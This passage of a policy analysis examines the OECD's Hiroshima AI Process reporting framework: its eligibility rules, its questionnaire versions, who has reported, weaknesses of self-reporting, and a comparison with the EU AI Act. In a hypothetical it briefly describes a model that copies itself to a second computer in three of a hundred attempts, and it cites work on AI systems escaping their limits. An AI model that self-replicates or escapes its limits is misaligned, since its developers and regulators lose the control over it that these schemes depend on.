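To be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. It must also develop or use "advanced" AI, but that condition excludes hardly anyone. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that the OECD counts any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An ordinary spam filter would qualify, although the G7 wrote the code for the makers of the most advanced models.

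The organisation then fills in the questionnaire. The 2025 version had 39 questions, most of them open, in seven sections that covered the code's eleven actions. Respondents could answer at any length and describe either a single model or the whole company. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, which is more structured. It has tick-boxes as well as text fields, and marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). It also includes questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

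According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They may ask for unpublished supporting material, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The organisation itself attests that its answers are accurate, so a company could describe a testing team it does not have and still pass these checks.

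The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. An organisation that also commits to the code appears with its logo under the "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD says the brand is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

The scheme's only penalty is delisting, so a company that never reports faces none. A company that has reported can be delisted if it goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate answers or acts against what it wrote. OECD staff do not check the substance of reports, so someone else would probably have to discover an inaccuracy before a company could be delisted for it.

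### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce reported in both years, as did the Japanese companies Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten. Google reported in 2025 and appears to have reported again in 2026. A Korean school, Fayston Preparatory, also reported, and its first report was 14 pages long. Anthropic's first report was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60, according to the table of submissions compiled by Bogen and colleagues.

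The number of reports has grown, although nine of the 25 organisations that took part in 2025, among them Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again by the end of November 2026. Their reports were by then more than a year old, which is a ground for delisting, but were still on the OECD's website. Much of the growth came from France, which had no participants in 2025 and ten in 2026. France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so the increase may be due more to French recruiting than to spontaneous demand for the questionnaire.

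At the May launch the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list six months later. The OECD at first asked for reports by 1 September to include in its next analysis, but *Inside AI risk management*, which it published in November, gives the cut-off as 15 January 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine leading AI companies, of which only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported to the OECD. Mistral has pledged to. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and China meets none of the eligibility conditions, so we cannot infer from their absence whether they would be willing to report. Meta and xAI are American and could report now, but have not.

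### What the reports contain

In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the first 20 submissions. Its staff later wrote that the study covered all 25 reports from 2025, but the last five arrived after it came out. The analysts compared the organisations' descriptions of themselves and did not test any systems. According to the summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they add safeguards.

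The analysts also found weaknesses. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or other technical markers, and mainly the larger firms were piloting them. Companies that sold to other businesses disclosed information mostly through contracts, which the public cannot read. Organisations commonly worked with governments and universities, but less often with civil society.

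Bogen and colleagues, from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed, used or observed the framework. Their survey included people who knew little about the framework, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on participants. They did not recruit a random sample. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all filed reports, donate to Brookings.

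They found the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. The organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Instead of answering in the report, some of the companies with the most to disclose linked to their own policy documents, which they can change or delete without changing the report.

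The reports are decent evidence that companies describe certain practices, weaker evidence that they follow them, and still weaker evidence that the Hiroshima code caused those practices. A developer that tests its models for help with biological weapons may do so because of the code, European law, a promise made elsewhere or fear of a scandal. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If so, EU law may explain some of the practices that seem to result from the G7's code.

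The best evidence of any effect concerns the reporting process itself. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit is real but modest, and the evidence comes from companies that chose to take part. A stronger test would compare reporters with similar companies that did not report, before and after 2023. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 reports will not settle the matter, because the OECD changed the questions.

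### One requirement in the code, the framework and the AI Act

The voluntary scheme differs from EU law on risk evaluation. An example is how Action 1 of the code, on testing before release, applies to the developer described earlier, whose model copies itself to a second computer in three out of a hundred attempts.

The OECD's original questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, would have required the developer to describe how it tested whether a model was fit to move "beyond the development stage", and a paragraph about red-teaming would have been enough. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* requires more detail. The developer ticks the kinds of testing it uses, including independent red-teaming, and indicates whether a national AI safety institute took part. It then explains how it defines thresholds for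 severe risks, who can approve a release and what evidence they need. If it has no formal thresholds, it may describe its decision process instead. It can answer truthfully without mentioning the three successful attempts, because the questions cover its procedures, not the results for a particular model.

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate others. The Act sets no limit for self-replication, so the developer would again have to judge whether three in a hundred was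 acceptable. But the Commission could demand the test records, run its own evaluation, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The two schemes also cover different organisations. The school in Korea can file a Hiroshima report, but it has no duties under Article 55 because it does not supply a model above the threshold. Meta and xAI can choose not to report to the OECD, but Article 55 still applies to them if they offer such a model in Europe. The same is true of the Chinese companies that are not eligible to report.

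The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus, have not changed this comparison much. They delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models still began as planned on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year.

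The EU also has a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is easy to confuse with the Hiroshima code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The legal duties it covers apply whether or not a company signs. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, and one that refuses, as Meta did in July 2025, has to show it by other means. The Hiroshima code is not backed by law, so a company that ignores it does not have to show compliance in some other way.

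Companies can still use much of the same work for both schemes. Ségerie and Salter, in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, report a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. It found that 80 per cent of the questions in version 2.0 concern matters covered by the EU rules, and that 58 per cent of those align strongly or partially with them. This means that about 46 per cent of all the questions align at least partially. Partial alignment may still leave a lot of extra work, but a company that has documented its tests for the EU can reuse the evidence in its public Hiroshima report.

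### Can self-reporting restrain a developer?

Critics of voluntary schemes argue that a company will not publish evidence against itself if nobody can make it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties raised a related objection in 2023. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of companies' own safety policies, concludes that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have a "limited basis" for judging whether current practices are adequate. Fischer and Presta (2026) similarly write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits, and that governments are demanding change.

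The record of the Hiroshima framework mostly supports the critics. Well-known developers have stayed out without consequences, and companies that pledged to report have not yet done so. Bogen and colleagues note that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework submitted a report. No developer is known to have delayed or withdrawn a model because of what it had told the OECD.

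Binding law does not guarantee prompt compliance either. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Five days after enforcement began, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and thought that 20 models lacked one, according to the preliminary count in its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). But the Commission can pursue the developers of those 20 models, while the OECD can only invite Meta to take part.

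Supporters reply that governments with different laws need companies to describe their practices in the same terms, so that a customer in Osaka and an official in Paris can understand the same report. They say the framework was never meant to do a regulator's job. Salesforce makes a commercial case for the framework in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, arguing that it makes AI governance less fragmented. Salesforce has filed two reports and sells to businesses that might read them, so it has an interest in the framework's success.

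The first round produced little common vocabulary. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues read, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one was mainly about models. Eight were written from a developer's point of view, six from a deployer's, and the rest took another approach. Participants asked the OECD for a glossary.

Version 2.0 looks better on this count. In 2025 the OECD's analysts could say only that "many" organisations or a "small number" did something, but tick-boxes now let them give exact counts. In the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, Russo and Choi report that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents and that 20 of those 26 have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model.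 These are still the companies' own accounts, but readers can now see that six of the 26 reported no specific way of identifying the risks. The claim about a common vocabulary is therefore starting to come true, at least among the companies that take part.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but companies objected strongly, arguing that scores would penalize honest companies and discourage others from joining. They have a point, since a company that admits a gap could score worse than one that hides it. But if nobody may compare the reports critically, a careful company gains little from publishing one. The Future of Life Institute avoids the problem by having a panel of independent experts grade companies whether or not they agree to it.

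Bogen and colleagues suggest several improvements short of a ranking. They want companies to say which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did the audit and what it found, to separate current practice from plans, and to include some numbers. They also suggest that governments could consider the reports when buying AI systems, which would give companies a financial reason to file one. Version 2.0, launched four months later, separated developers from deployers and added structured answers, both of which they had also recommended. The OECD still does not verify what companies write, and disclosing audits would probably do more to answer the critics than any of the other proposed changes.

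### Support outside the G7 and silence at Évian

Japan and its partners have also looked for support from other governments. By January 2026, 57 countries and one region had joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, whose members endorse the aims of the process. A Partners' Community of 27 companies and international organisations helped them to put it into practice. The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and adopted an action plan for the year, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Membership has not always let a country's companies take part. In January, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations could not file a report because of the eligibility rules. (They were unsure about three of the 13, which are in the EU.)

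G7 leaders have given the process less attention. They met at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, less than three weeks after the OECD launched version 2.0 alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The leaders did discuss AI, especially child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, which the 2023 code also calls for. They had lunch with technology executives, including some from Meta and Mistral, neither of which has filed a report.

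Other forums competed for governments' attention that summer. In July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 members. Later that month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Chinese companies cannot file a Hiroshima report, and the Friends Group, despite its size, has no authority over their models.
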